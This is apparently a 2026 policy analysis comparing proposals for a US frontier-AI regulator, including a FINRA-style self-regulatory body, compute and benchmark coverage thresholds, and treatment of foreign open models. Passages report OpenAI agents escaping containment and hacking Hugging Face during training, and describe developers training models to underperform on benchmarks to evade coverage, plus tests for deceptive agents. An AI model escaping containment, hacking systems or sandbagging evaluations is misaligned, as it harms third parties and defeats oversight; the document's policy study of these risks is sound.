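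Hassabis doesn't mention Thomas or the FARO in the essay. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World soon noted its resemblance to Thomas's article. Hassabis's main additions were the seats for open-source representatives and the plan for the body to test models itself from the start.

### The interview and the year-end target

In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, published the same day, Hassabis said that independent members should make up a majority of the board, which he had not said in the essay, and should include winners of computer science's Turing Award. Government representatives would also have seats. He called the cyber risks of 2026 "warning shots" and thought that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have the same cyber abilities, along with far more dangerous biological and nuclear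 ones.

This is why Hassabis wanted the Standards Body set up within months, ideally "before year-end". He had already spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials, and called what he was hearing from the administration "very positive". He planned to lobby policymakers in Washington the following week, according to Claims Journal.

The target was very ambitious for a body that still had no supervisor, staff or tests, and Hassabis looks almost certain to miss it. In mid-September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described Trump and Congress as being in no hurry to act on the industry's warnings. When AI executives met Trump at the White House on 29 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

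The administration started something like his voluntary phase in August, under the June order. But Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), citing people familiar with the framework, reported that a mixed group of officials would carry out the reviews rather than a new body, and that open-weight models appeared to fall outside the framework. Hassabis was worried about losing control of those models.

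### What other company leaders said

The essay drew praise from people who rarely praise one another, but most of it was vague. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the proposal "thoughtful". Musk went a little further, calling it "a thoughtful framework overall and certainly a good starting point for discussions". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called it "important" and said that the goal was "a frontier ecosystem that promotes innovation and choice", according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. Kahn says that Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman both endorsed the idea, but does not quote Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now runs Microsoft AI.

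None of these remarks commits a company to pay for the body, hand over a model or accept a failing grade. Altman's was probably the most polite and the least committal, because he was promoting a different plan, an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nadella's came closer to an endorsement, though an opponent of regulation could also support "innovation and choice". Musk committed only to a discussion, but even that was of some interest because xAI was the only major lab that Thomas had listed as outside the Frontier Model Forum.

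Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised the proposal most warmly, calling it "excellent". He also said he thought everyone at the frontier agreed that third parties should test AI systems and that the results should help shape standards and policy, which falls well short of requiring systems to pass the tests. Anthropic wanted to go further than Hassabis did. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei favoured a federal agency with the power to block a release from its first day.

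The most useful support may have come from David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had attacked the push for government approval of models. According to Kahn, Sacks thought Hassabis's idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. An industry body therefore had a chance of being accepted by one of the administration's strongest opponents of licensing, at least as long as the body was voluntary. The proposal was widely praised, but Martin Peers of The Information wrote that the accolades "won't get us far".

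### How the Bessent plan compares

Bloomberg reported that the Bessent plan was broadly in line with Hassabis's. Kahn went further, writing that the administration was considering "exactly this kind" of body. The table shows how much of these two accounts could be verified.

| | Hassabis's essay | The Bessent plan, as Bloomberg reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A public-private partnership or SRO, much like FINRA | An "independent regulatory agency" similar to FINRA |
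| Supervisor | The federal government, with no agency named | The SEC |
| Funding | Mostly from industry | Unknown |
| Board | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Unknown |
| Who shapes the standards | The Standards Body, at first in consultation with the labs | AI companies and Wall Street firms would have a larger joint role |
| What the tests cover | Cyber, biological and other serious risks, and signs of deception | Unknown |
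| Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary, then a required pass | Unknown, but closer to the voluntary June order than to export controls |
| Exemptions | Models below the frontier | Unknown |

Both plans call for an industry-backed regulator under federal oversight, but Kahn overstates the similarity when he writes "exactly." The clearest difference is Wall Street's role. Hassabis mentions no role for banks or other businesses that a dangerous model might harm. Financial firms could be a powerful counterweight to the AI companies, but banks mainly want to keep hackers out of their systems and have no special reason to push for good tests of biological risk.

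Hassabis's essay appeared too late to be the source of the Bessent plan. His private briefings might have influenced it, but Bloomberg did not report that they had. Officials could also have found the idea in Google's paper, or in Thomas's article, which had been public since April.

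## Why a self-regulatory body, and not another kind of regulator

Thomas, Google and Hassabis recommend an SRO for largely the same reasons. They argue that frontier AI changes faster than the government can write rules, that the people who understand it mostly work for the companies, and that the government cannot pay enough to hire them away. An industry-funded body, they say, could avoid these problems while a public agency kept final authority. Each claim is at least partly true, but together they make a better case for private testing of models than for letting companies write the rules.

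### Speed

A federal agency normally has to propose a rule, invite comments and consider them before the rule can bind anyone, and Congress can be even slower. Even Dario Amodei, who wants a government regulator, complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in the years Congress can take to act, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre.

An SRO might not write binding rules much faster than another kind of regulator. FINRA's rule on elderly customers' accounts took 28 months. An AI body would save more time by changing its tests without changing its rules. If the rule says only that a model must pass the current tests, staff can replace an outdated test in days. Joseph Hoefer relies on this in his conservative case for an SRO, *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He cites CAISI's view that assessing frontier models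 requires "quick-turnaround" evaluations and methods that keep evolving.

But CAISI is a government body, and its record of evaluations suggests that government testers can work quickly too. The process slows down when a test decides whether a company may sell its product. A lab that failed a test introduced last week would want notice, a chance to object and an appeal, whoever employed the testers.

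Thomas also concedes that an SRO might move slowly, because the easiest thing for it to do would be to write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. His remedy is to let a supervisor impose its own rule. That works only if the supervisor could write a competent rule, and the case for an SRO starts from doubt that a government agency can do so.

### Expertise

House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that Congress is not the expert on AI because "we are not in the frontier labs with them" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). Amodei argues more generally, crediting the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs.

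Thomas proposes two ways to bring the companies' knowledge into the SRO. Developers would lend employees to the committees that draft rules, while permanent staff would answer to the SRO's board. Each developer would name safety officers, who would form a cross-company committee with direct access to the board. The SRO could license these officers, who would then be personally accountable for the evaluations they signed and could keep their licences if they changed employers.

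However, some of the relevant expertise is already outside the companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a universal jailbreak, and METR, an independent evaluator, had access to unreleased models at four labs at once for a month this spring. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives both examples in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). OpenAI points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the federal government also has classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear defence that no private company can replicate.

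A lab knows best how it trained a model, but a government biologist may know better whether the model's answers would help someone make a weapon. Outside testers mainly need access from the companies, and a statute could require that without giving the companies any part in writing the rules.

### Pay and budgets

Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. Civil-service pay is far lower. An SRO could pay market salaries, and Thomas would fund it through a charge on the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Congress would set upper and lower limits on the charge but would not have to approve the funding every year.

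Congress may be willing to spend more on CAISI. According to Enterprise DNA, a draft House bill would authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, about ten times what Congress approved in January. At Thomas's price, that would pay for 100 engineers and leave nothing for computing or other expenses. OpenAI wants Congress to give CAISI hiring powers like those of CHIPS for America, the Commerce Department's semiconductor programme, so it can recruit quickly and offer competitive pay.

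Thomas accepts that, in theory, an ordinary agency could have every advantage of an SRO. Congress could let it hire outside the civil-service pay scale, fund it through charges on the industry, exempt it from the usual rulemaking timetable, and put industry experts on its technical committees. But he writes that Congress has never given a direct regulator these features, though it has repeatedly combined them in SROs.

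This makes the case for an SRO depend on what Congress will pass rather than on which regulator would work best. Congress has already given some agencies more freedom over funding and pay. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded mainly by fees from those banks and sets its own pay scales, though its salaries are far below $1 million. Thomas is probably right that legislators would more readily let a private body pay such salaries than approve them for civil servants.

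Even with an SRO, the government would still have to hire experts. Thomas wants the supervisor to evaluate frontier models before release as one of its core functions, and the supervisor would also have to judge whether the SRO's rules were good. Congress would therefore still have to solve the pay problem, though on a smaller scale.

### Keeping the last word

A public agency has to control an SRO closely enough to protect the public but loosely enough to preserve the advantages of self-regulation. William Gruver, a retired Goldman Sachs partner, thinks finance has managed this. In *FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (Gruver, 2026), he credits President Franklin Roosevelt with choosing self-regulation over calls to nationalise the banks, and says that the SEC still keeps "a critical distance" from the SROs. He also says that no investor would use a broker outside FINRA, and expects customers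 to avoid AI products from companies outside an SRO. But investors' use of FINRA brokers is poor evidence that they trust FINRA, because the law requires nearly every broker to belong to it.

*Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) describes how the SEC came to supervise self-regulation more closely. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". Self-regulation then fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control. Frazier writes that the SEC has since moved from behind the door "to standing in the room". He thinks some of the added supervision was justified, since expulsion from FINRA can end a firm's business. But he expects an AI body with power over billions of dollars of products to attract the same close supervision, along with the approvals, appeals and delays that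 an SRO is meant to avoid.

Frazier's argument about delay is persuasive, but a self-regulatory body would keep its other advantages, as FINRA has kept its own funding and examiners. Hoefer would accept that trade-off, which he sums up as "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". Under his proposal, the supervisor could rewrite binding rules and would review serious penalties before they took effect. Any compulsory scheme would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

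Frazier would instead split the work among several private bodies, each under an agency with expertise in the field. A body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models were covered and set minimum standards for evaluation. Only a government agency could make a final decision to block a model. This would suit a specialised model well, but a general-purpose one might need clearance from several bodies and would have to wait for the slowest. There is also no obvious choice among the existing agencies to oversee loss of control, the risk that a system escapes human direction.

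### Amodei's aviation model

In his June essay, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. He wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs before airlines can fly them. A qualified third party would test each model above a certain size for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.

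The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is looser than the comparison with aviation suggests. Developers would test their own models and regularly engage at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's risk report. The evaluator would not have to finish before a release. A government agency could step in if the developer had skipped a required step, if the evaluator had lacked independence or access, or if either had found a significant risk of catastrophe.

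Anthropic then lists ways to restrain the agency. Congress could forbid it from acting on its own assessment of the risk, or make it go to court for every remedy, with temporary orders for imminent dangers. The FAA, by contrast, can refuse a certificate without a court's permission. So although Amodei asked for a power to block releases, his company presented that power as one option among several and said that policymakers could start with a lighter one.

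Anthropic had reason to be careful about arbitrary decisions. It published the framework on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5. Finding the evaluators is the harder problem. Anthropic admits that no mature system of independent evaluation exists yet, and suggests that the government or a common industry fund could pay evaluators so that they would not depend on any one developer.

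### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI published its plan on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order. OpenAI wanted civilians at CAISI, not the National Security Agency, to oversee frontier safety. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) noted this difference from the order.

Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would test each model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block anything. The developer would decide what to do, then publish the findings and explain its response. Every large developer would also hire an independent auditor once a year.

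Publicity would put some pressure on a lab not to ignore a bad result, since few companies would want to announce that they had released a model against the government's advice. But a lab that expected to fall behind its competitors might accept the embarrassment, and the plan gives CAISI no way to stop the release.

OpenAI's deadline is a bigger weakness. If CAISI did not finish in time because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI would depend on congressional appropriations, so Congress could disable the system just by underfunding CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most of what the plan needs "has yet to be built", and that policymakers, not OpenAI, would have to build most of it.

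### The Senate plans

John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, favours a "light touch" but told reporters that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me". In September he was drafting a bill with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes its terms, which Reuters learned from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block certain models that it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

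Gadinis describes Thune's plan as an office with the power to block a release, but the reported terms did not specify which officials would hold that power. The negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the tests, with Klobuchar wanting government experts to take part. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions.

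A duty of care would partly solve the problem of speed, because Congress would not need to rewrite it whenever the technology changed. But a lab would not know in advance what counted as reasonable care. A dispute like the one over Fable 5 could easily happen again, although a judge could settle it.

Campaigners wanted the Senate to be stricter. On 16 September, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups asked for government-set standards and compulsory independent audits in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They wrote that technology companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules" on safety. Thomas's SRO would not meet this demand because companies would help to draft its rules, even though a government supervisor would have to approve them.

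Senator Bernie Sanders went much further, announcing a bill on 3 September to ban superintelligence permanently (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the regulator as a cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers. It would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison.

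Sanders would make AI companies wait for regulation, whereas every other plan is meant to help regulation keep up with AI. Any delay in setting up the agency would then cost the companies money, so they would have a strong reason to help set it up quickly. But the agency would still need experts, and the sponsors do not explain how it would attract or pay them. Their definition of superintelligence is also very broad, covering any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some existing models arguably qualify, in which case the agency would have to ban systems it was meant to review.

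### Gadinis's accounting board

Gadinis opposes a new agency because the president could dismiss its head. He proposes that an independent board write a safety standard and that outside auditors check whether each lab has met it.

Gadinis thinks the labs have already built much of what regulation requires. They publish safety frameworks and test reports, and some have elaborate internal reviews. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and once led the company to refuse to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. But no independent party checks that the companies carried out these procedures, and Gadinis does not trust a company's structure to enforce them. He cites OpenAI's non-profit board, which was supposed to restrain its chief executive but "dissolved on contact with him".

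His model is the way international accounting standards are set. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write the standards, and for a quarter of a century it was, in his word, a club. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 a board replaced the committee. Its full-time members had left their firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over who could sit on the board, but no power over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. The United States has its own board of similar design.

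The history supports Gadinis's claim that a private body can become independent of the industry that founded it. But this took 28 years and pressure from a government regulator, so it is weak evidence that AI can do without one. Accountants also have an easier task. An auditor checks whether a company has described its finances fairly, so a company that is losing money can still pass. A safety standard has to set a limit on how dangerous a frontier model can be, and there is no agreed way to measure that danger. If the standard covered only procedures, a lab could follow all of them and still release a dangerous model.

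### The designs compared

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRO, in Thomas's version | The SRO, with the supervisor's approval | The SRO and its supervisor | The SRO, subject to appeal, or the supervisor | Computing providers and their customers fund the SRO |
| Amodei and Anthropic | Congress names the risks; an agency sets standards for evaluators | Developers, plus an agency or authorised private evaluators | The government, possibly only through a court | Government or a common industry fund could pay evaluators |
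| OpenAI | Congress, with technical standards from CAISI | CAISI and certified private assessors | Only the developer | Taxpayers fund CAISI; developers hire auditors |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Congress, through a duty of care | Undecided in September | The government, subject to challenge in court | Not reported |
| Sanders and Casar | A cabinet-level agency, under a ban set by Congress | The agency would monitor and review models | The agency | Not specified |
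| Gadinis | An independent board | Labs, with outside auditors checking compliance | In accounting, neither the board nor the auditors can stop a product | In accounting, a foundation pays the board and companies pay their auditors |

Several of these plans use private testers, so the arguments about pay and expertise do not favour an SRO in particular. Amodei's authorised evaluators could also earn market salaries and change their methods quickly. The SRO differs because the companies would help write the rules that bind them. Its supporters therefore have to show that these rules would be better, or at least arrive sooner, by enough to justify the conflict of interest.

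### The case for no new regulator

Some people would prefer to have none of these bodies. Johnson said in September that "we may need to do something", but stressed existing guardrails and corporate responsibility. A free-market opponent of regulation could add that labs already have commercial reasons to avoid disasters, as Anthropic showed when it held back Mythos, and that officials know less than the labs and would probably write bad rules.

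Amodei says a similar worry guided Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. The company expected serious risks but could not tell what form they would take, so it feared that an early law would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. It supported only transparency laws until it had better evidence. He thinks Mythos supplied that evidence for cyberattacks and that biological risks may soon follow. This is a good answer to the claim that regulation is premature, but it is weaker for loss of control because that danger is harder to specify.

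Labs' commercial incentive to be cautious is also limited, because a lab bears the full cost of delaying a model but only part of the harm if a criminal uses it to attack a hospital. Thomas's examples of labs that weakened their safety commitments under competition suggest that good intentions do not reliably make up for this weak incentive.

Trump also opposed new guardrails, but he argued for presidential control rather than a free market. He posted on 14 September that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That would leave companies exposed to the kind of sudden intervention they had faced in June, and they would still have to follow state laws. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then rewrote it this year and added separate requirements for conversational AI. Hoefer points out that a national company serving the state has to follow every change.

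## Which models and companies would be covered

Hassabis would use benchmark scores to decide which models and companies a new regulator covers. Thomas would use the amount of computing that went into training, and Anthropic would use a combination of computing and company size. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or multiplication.

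| | Hassabis | Thomas | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers coverage | A model reaches certain scores on a set of benchmarks | A company maintains a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOPs or more | A company develops models that need more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| Who keeps the line up to date | The Standards Body | The supervisor, with advice from the SRO | A government agency reviews the criteria at least once a year |
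| Models used only inside the developer | No review until release | Must pass safety tests before internal use | The developer reports on any that are substantially riskier than its public models |

### How a developer could stay outside

A developer could stay below a benchmark threshold by training its model to do badly on the benchmark and restoring the ability later. It would have little reason to do this in Hassabis's voluntary phase, because the title of Frontier Lab is supposed to be attractive. Some labs might even train their models to the test to earn it. Once a pass became compulsory, the title would bring burdens, and labs would be tempted to score low instead. Hassabis wants the Standards Body eventually to write tests that the labs have not seen, which would make both kinds of cheating harder.

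Computing is harder to hide, at least in the United States, because a large training run generates bills for chips and electricity. But a developer could stop just below the threshold or leave the later stages of training out of its count. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, closes the second loophole. It also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and it counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Thomas would also let officials designate companies case by case if they had plainly organised themselves to evade the rules. That might catch a developer that used distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model gains much of the larger one's ability, but it is not clear that the larger one's computing should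 count towards the small model's total.

A parent company could avoid a financial trigger by putting its best model into a subsidiary with hardly any revenue, which is presumably why SB 53 includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates. Anthropic's version of the trigger would also not cover a lab that spent $900 million a year on research and sold nothing, however dangerous its model was.

### Frontier models under the compute line

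Thomas chose 10²⁶ FLOPs in July because only a few models on the market exceeded it. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that had advanced the frontier. Outsiders had assumed that the models took far more, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Counting reinforcement learning, as California does, would not bring these models above the threshold, because the figure already included it, as a co-founder of Anthropic confirmed.

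Thomas's rule would probably still cover Anthropic. A company would have to join if even one of its models exceeded the threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), thinks Mythos and Fable may well have done so. But if the SRO used the same threshold to choose which models to test, it would skip some of the year's best models. A rival that matched Anthropic's methods but never trained a model above the threshold would not have to join.

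Anthropic's own threshold is ten times lower and would cover more of these models, though Anthropic has not published how far below 10²⁶ each of them fell. A lower threshold would also cover more harmless models, and any fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs and that techniques developed since then have cut the requirement to a third. A developer could then build an equally capable model with 10²⁶ FLOPs, and one more improvement would put such a model under Thomas's threshold. Nesov is guessing at both figures, but the same thing would eventually happen with any others.

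Other measurements of training have similar problems. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan replied with a counterexample from OpenAI's own models. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of overall capability and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137. A threshold based on loss alone could therefore have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3.

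This is a strong argument for Hassabis's approach of measuring what a model can do. Thomas and Anthropic both expect to need a capability threshold eventually, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that they should start with one. But a capability threshold requires testing a model before anyone knows whether it is covered. A low compute threshold could still help decide who has to run the benchmarks, as long as the scores determine who is covered.

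### Last year's frontier at a lower price

In 2027, a start-up might build a model as good at hacking as Mythos was in April 2026, for a small fraction of the cost. The compute threshold would not cover the model, and Anthropic's financial triggers would probably not cover the company. Hassabis's benchmarks might not cover the model either, because he wants the Standards Body to update the thresholds as AI advances. A model that was Frontier-class one year could then be exempt the next.

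The model would be at least as capable of breaking into a hospital's computers as Mythos was. The hospital might be safer by then if it had used the intervening year to fix its software, but there is no similar fix for a new pathogen. The threshold should therefore depend on what a model can do and should not rise merely because other models have improved. The drawback is that more developers would cross a fixed threshold every year, including some start-ups and university groups, which could least afford the reviews.

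The government's voluntary framework of August has the same weakness. It covers closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), and in the ordinary sense of the phrase, a model stops being state of the art once enough others overtake it. The Xinhua article also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that developers and officials might disagree about what the phrase means.

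### Models that stay inside the lab

A model can do harm before anyone sells it. Xinhua reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models broke into other companies' systems during training. In one incident, OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, California said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. A law can evidently cover a developer without requiring it to report an incident like this one.

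Hassabis's review would begin at most 30 days before release, and his compulsory test would apply only to models deployed in the American market. A lab could therefore use a more powerful model internally for months, perhaps to help build the next one, without showing it to the Standards Body. This is realistic because the most capable system on the chart Kaplan published is an unreleased one that Anthropic uses internally.

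Thomas would close this gap by making internal models pass the same safety evaluations. His rule is the safest of the three, but it is hard to say when internal "deployment" starts, because researchers try out unfinished versions of a model throughout its training. It might be more practical to require the evaluations before a model gets internet access or starts doing the lab's own research. Anthropic's reports would be easier to produce, but they would come only every six months, which is a long time to leave a dangerous system running.

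Nguyen and colleagues want the labs to promise outside evaluators access to internal systems in the same multi-year agreements that commit them to funding, so that a lab could not quietly drop one commitment and keep the other. Evaluators would at least learn that an internal model existed, but access alone would not let them stop the lab from using it.

### Who should set the threshold

Whoever sets the threshold decides which companies bear the cost of the rules and which can vote on them. Thomas would have the supervisor set it, because existing members would be tempted to set it low to burden smaller rivals or high to keep newcomers from voting. He wants start-ups that train frontier models to be members so that somebody represents their interests, and thinks the cost of taking part would be trivial compared with their spending on computing.

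Hassabis leaves the benchmarks to the Standards Body, which would at first develop its evaluations in consultation with the labs. This is practical because the people who write the tests will be the first to know when one has become too easy, but it would give the labs some influence over who counts as a Frontier Lab. It would be better for the body's staff to propose changes and the supervisor to decide on them, quickly and in public.

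In California, by contrast, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the legal definitions, and the legislature decides whether to make them. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, four weeks after Kaplan's disclosure, and new ones are due every year after that. Legislators are more accountable than a supervisor, but waiting for a yearly report and then a bill is a slow way to correct a number in the definitions that is already wrong.

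Voting rights in the regulator can be separate from the duty to follow its rules. SB 53 regulates developers without requiring them to join any organization, and Thomas would separate voting rights from the duty to comply for foreign companies.

### Kimi K3 and Thomas's registry

Of the three thresholds, benchmarks are the most useful for foreign models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Kimi models are open-weight, so American testers can run them without Moonshot's help. Testers cannot check how much computing power a Chinese company used, and outsiders were badly wrong even about how much Anthropic used. Moonshot's revenue and research budget would be just as hard to verify, and they are poor measures of what its model can do.

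Thomas proposes making foreign developers follow the rules without letting them join the SRO. Their employees could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests, and Congress would not let a Chinese company vote on American rules or examine Mythos's hacking abilities. He compares foreign developers to foreign companies that list shares on American exchanges under rules they had no part in writing.

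For closed foreign models, he would put the legal duty on the businesses that supply them to Americans. Cloud hosts, resellers and other deployers could not offer a model until the SRO had certified that the U.S. version complied with its rules.

An open-weight model needs a different procedure because its developer has no reason to cooperate and anyone may already have a copy. Thomas's supervisor would test such models at public expense and keep a registry of those that passed, and businesses could deploy only registered models. If a model failed, a company that wanted to use it could propose a fix and pay for another test. Each company deploying a model would also have to attest, under penalty, that it had not fine-tuned the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

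The last requirement could be hard to meet, because many businesses choose open models so that they can alter them. Thomson Reuters told Reuters that it had "substantially retrained" Alibaba's Qwen, and the coding tool Cursor's Composer 2 model is built on a version of Kimi. A company can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while training it for a harmless purpose, and might not know that its attestation was false. Thomas's membership rule is also unclear, because it applies to any entity "maintaining" a sufficiently large model, which might include a small company that had adapted someone else's. California avoids this problem by covering only developers that used, or intend to use, that much computing themselves, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

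Thomas admits that no blocking technique will stop a determined user from reaching a foreign model. He argues that controlling businesses would still be worthwhile because they account for most of the use and much of the risk. He is probably right about the use but less convincing about the risk, at least for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because a criminal can download an open model and run it on a private or foreign machine. A registry would be much better at keeping a bank from installing an unsafe model than at protecting it from a hacker who used one.

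### What happened to the proposed ban

Hess (2026) reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* that in August the administration was considering a simpler policy, a ban on Chinese open models, despite an outcry from Nvidia and other technology companies. The administration had not imposed a ban by late November.

Officials had hesitated over similar measures for months. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American dealings with listed companies. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). After Kimi K3 appeared in July, officials discussed discouraging the use of Chinese models without a ban, through limits on government purchases and warnings about cybersecurity, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban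 Chinese AI* (2026). Bessent said that month that the government could sanction Chinese companies that had stolen intellectual property by distilling American models.

By 20 November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a much milder idea, which was to make American companies disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. It was unclear whether even this idea had much support. A ban would have hurt many American businesses. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, DoorDash has sent some tasks to Kimi, and in October the three most popular models on the marketplace OpenRouter were all Chinese.

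Congress has focused on the government's own use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. A Senate defence bill would impose a similar rule on the Pentagon and extend it to models substantially derived from Chinese ones, including by distillation. Neither bill was law when Zhou (2026) described them in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

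These bills classify models by nationality, whereas Thomas's registry would classify them by test results, so it could admit a safe Chinese model and reject a dangerous American one. But the registry would need a law against deploying unregistered models, which would effectively ban every open model until someone cleared it. An administration reluctant to ban Chinese models outright might find that hard to accept, especially if testing was slow.

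### Whether other countries would accept the verdict

Foreign governments will have to decide whether to allow American models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, expects many of them to want confidence first that a model has been properly tested for safety. Hassabis hopes an American framework would lead to shared international standards. Google proposes reciprocity, under which each country would test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals. Thomas considers Google's proposal the lasting solution and his own certification scheme and registry near-term measures.

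Reciprocity depends on trust between testers. It could plausibly work between the United States and Britain, whose AI Security Institute already examines American models before release. But the United States is unlikely to accept the Chinese government's approval of Kimi K3, so it would still need something like Thomas's registry for the foreign models that worry it most. Countries would also have to agree roughly on which models to cover, because if the United States exempted a model that another country considered dangerous, that country would have no American approval to recognise.

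Nguyen and colleagues expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry judge models on their behalf. The Commerce Department gave them another reason for caution in June, when its order cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including citizens of allied countries. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the government's supposedly voluntary reviews as "backed by the threat of immediate imposition of export controls". An ally that relied on American testing would depend on a government that might suddenly withdraw the model.

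Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for representatives of allied governments from the start. Thomas's objection to foreign companies would apply less strongly to these representatives, because they would not be voting on rules for their own products. Secrecy would be harder to resolve, because under Nguyen and colleagues' plan the body would issue unclassified ratings, give confidential findings to the lab, and keep the details of dangerous capabilities classified. Britain might see those details through its close intelligence ties with Washington. A government that saw only the rating would have to trust evidence it could not check, and would have good reason to keep its own testers.

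## What testing a model before release could establish

Testing can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but showing that a model is safe to release is much harder. A model may do badly on a test of a dangerous ability that it has, and its safety also depends on who uses it and how well other people can defend themselves. Anyone relying on the regulator's tests, such as a foreign government or an American hospital, would need to understand these limits.

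### What the tests would cover

Hassabis wants the Standards Body to measure what models can do in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. It would also test agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, for signs of deception or attempts to get around their guardrails. And it would check for good practices, such as watermarking AI-generated images and producing reasoning that people can read.

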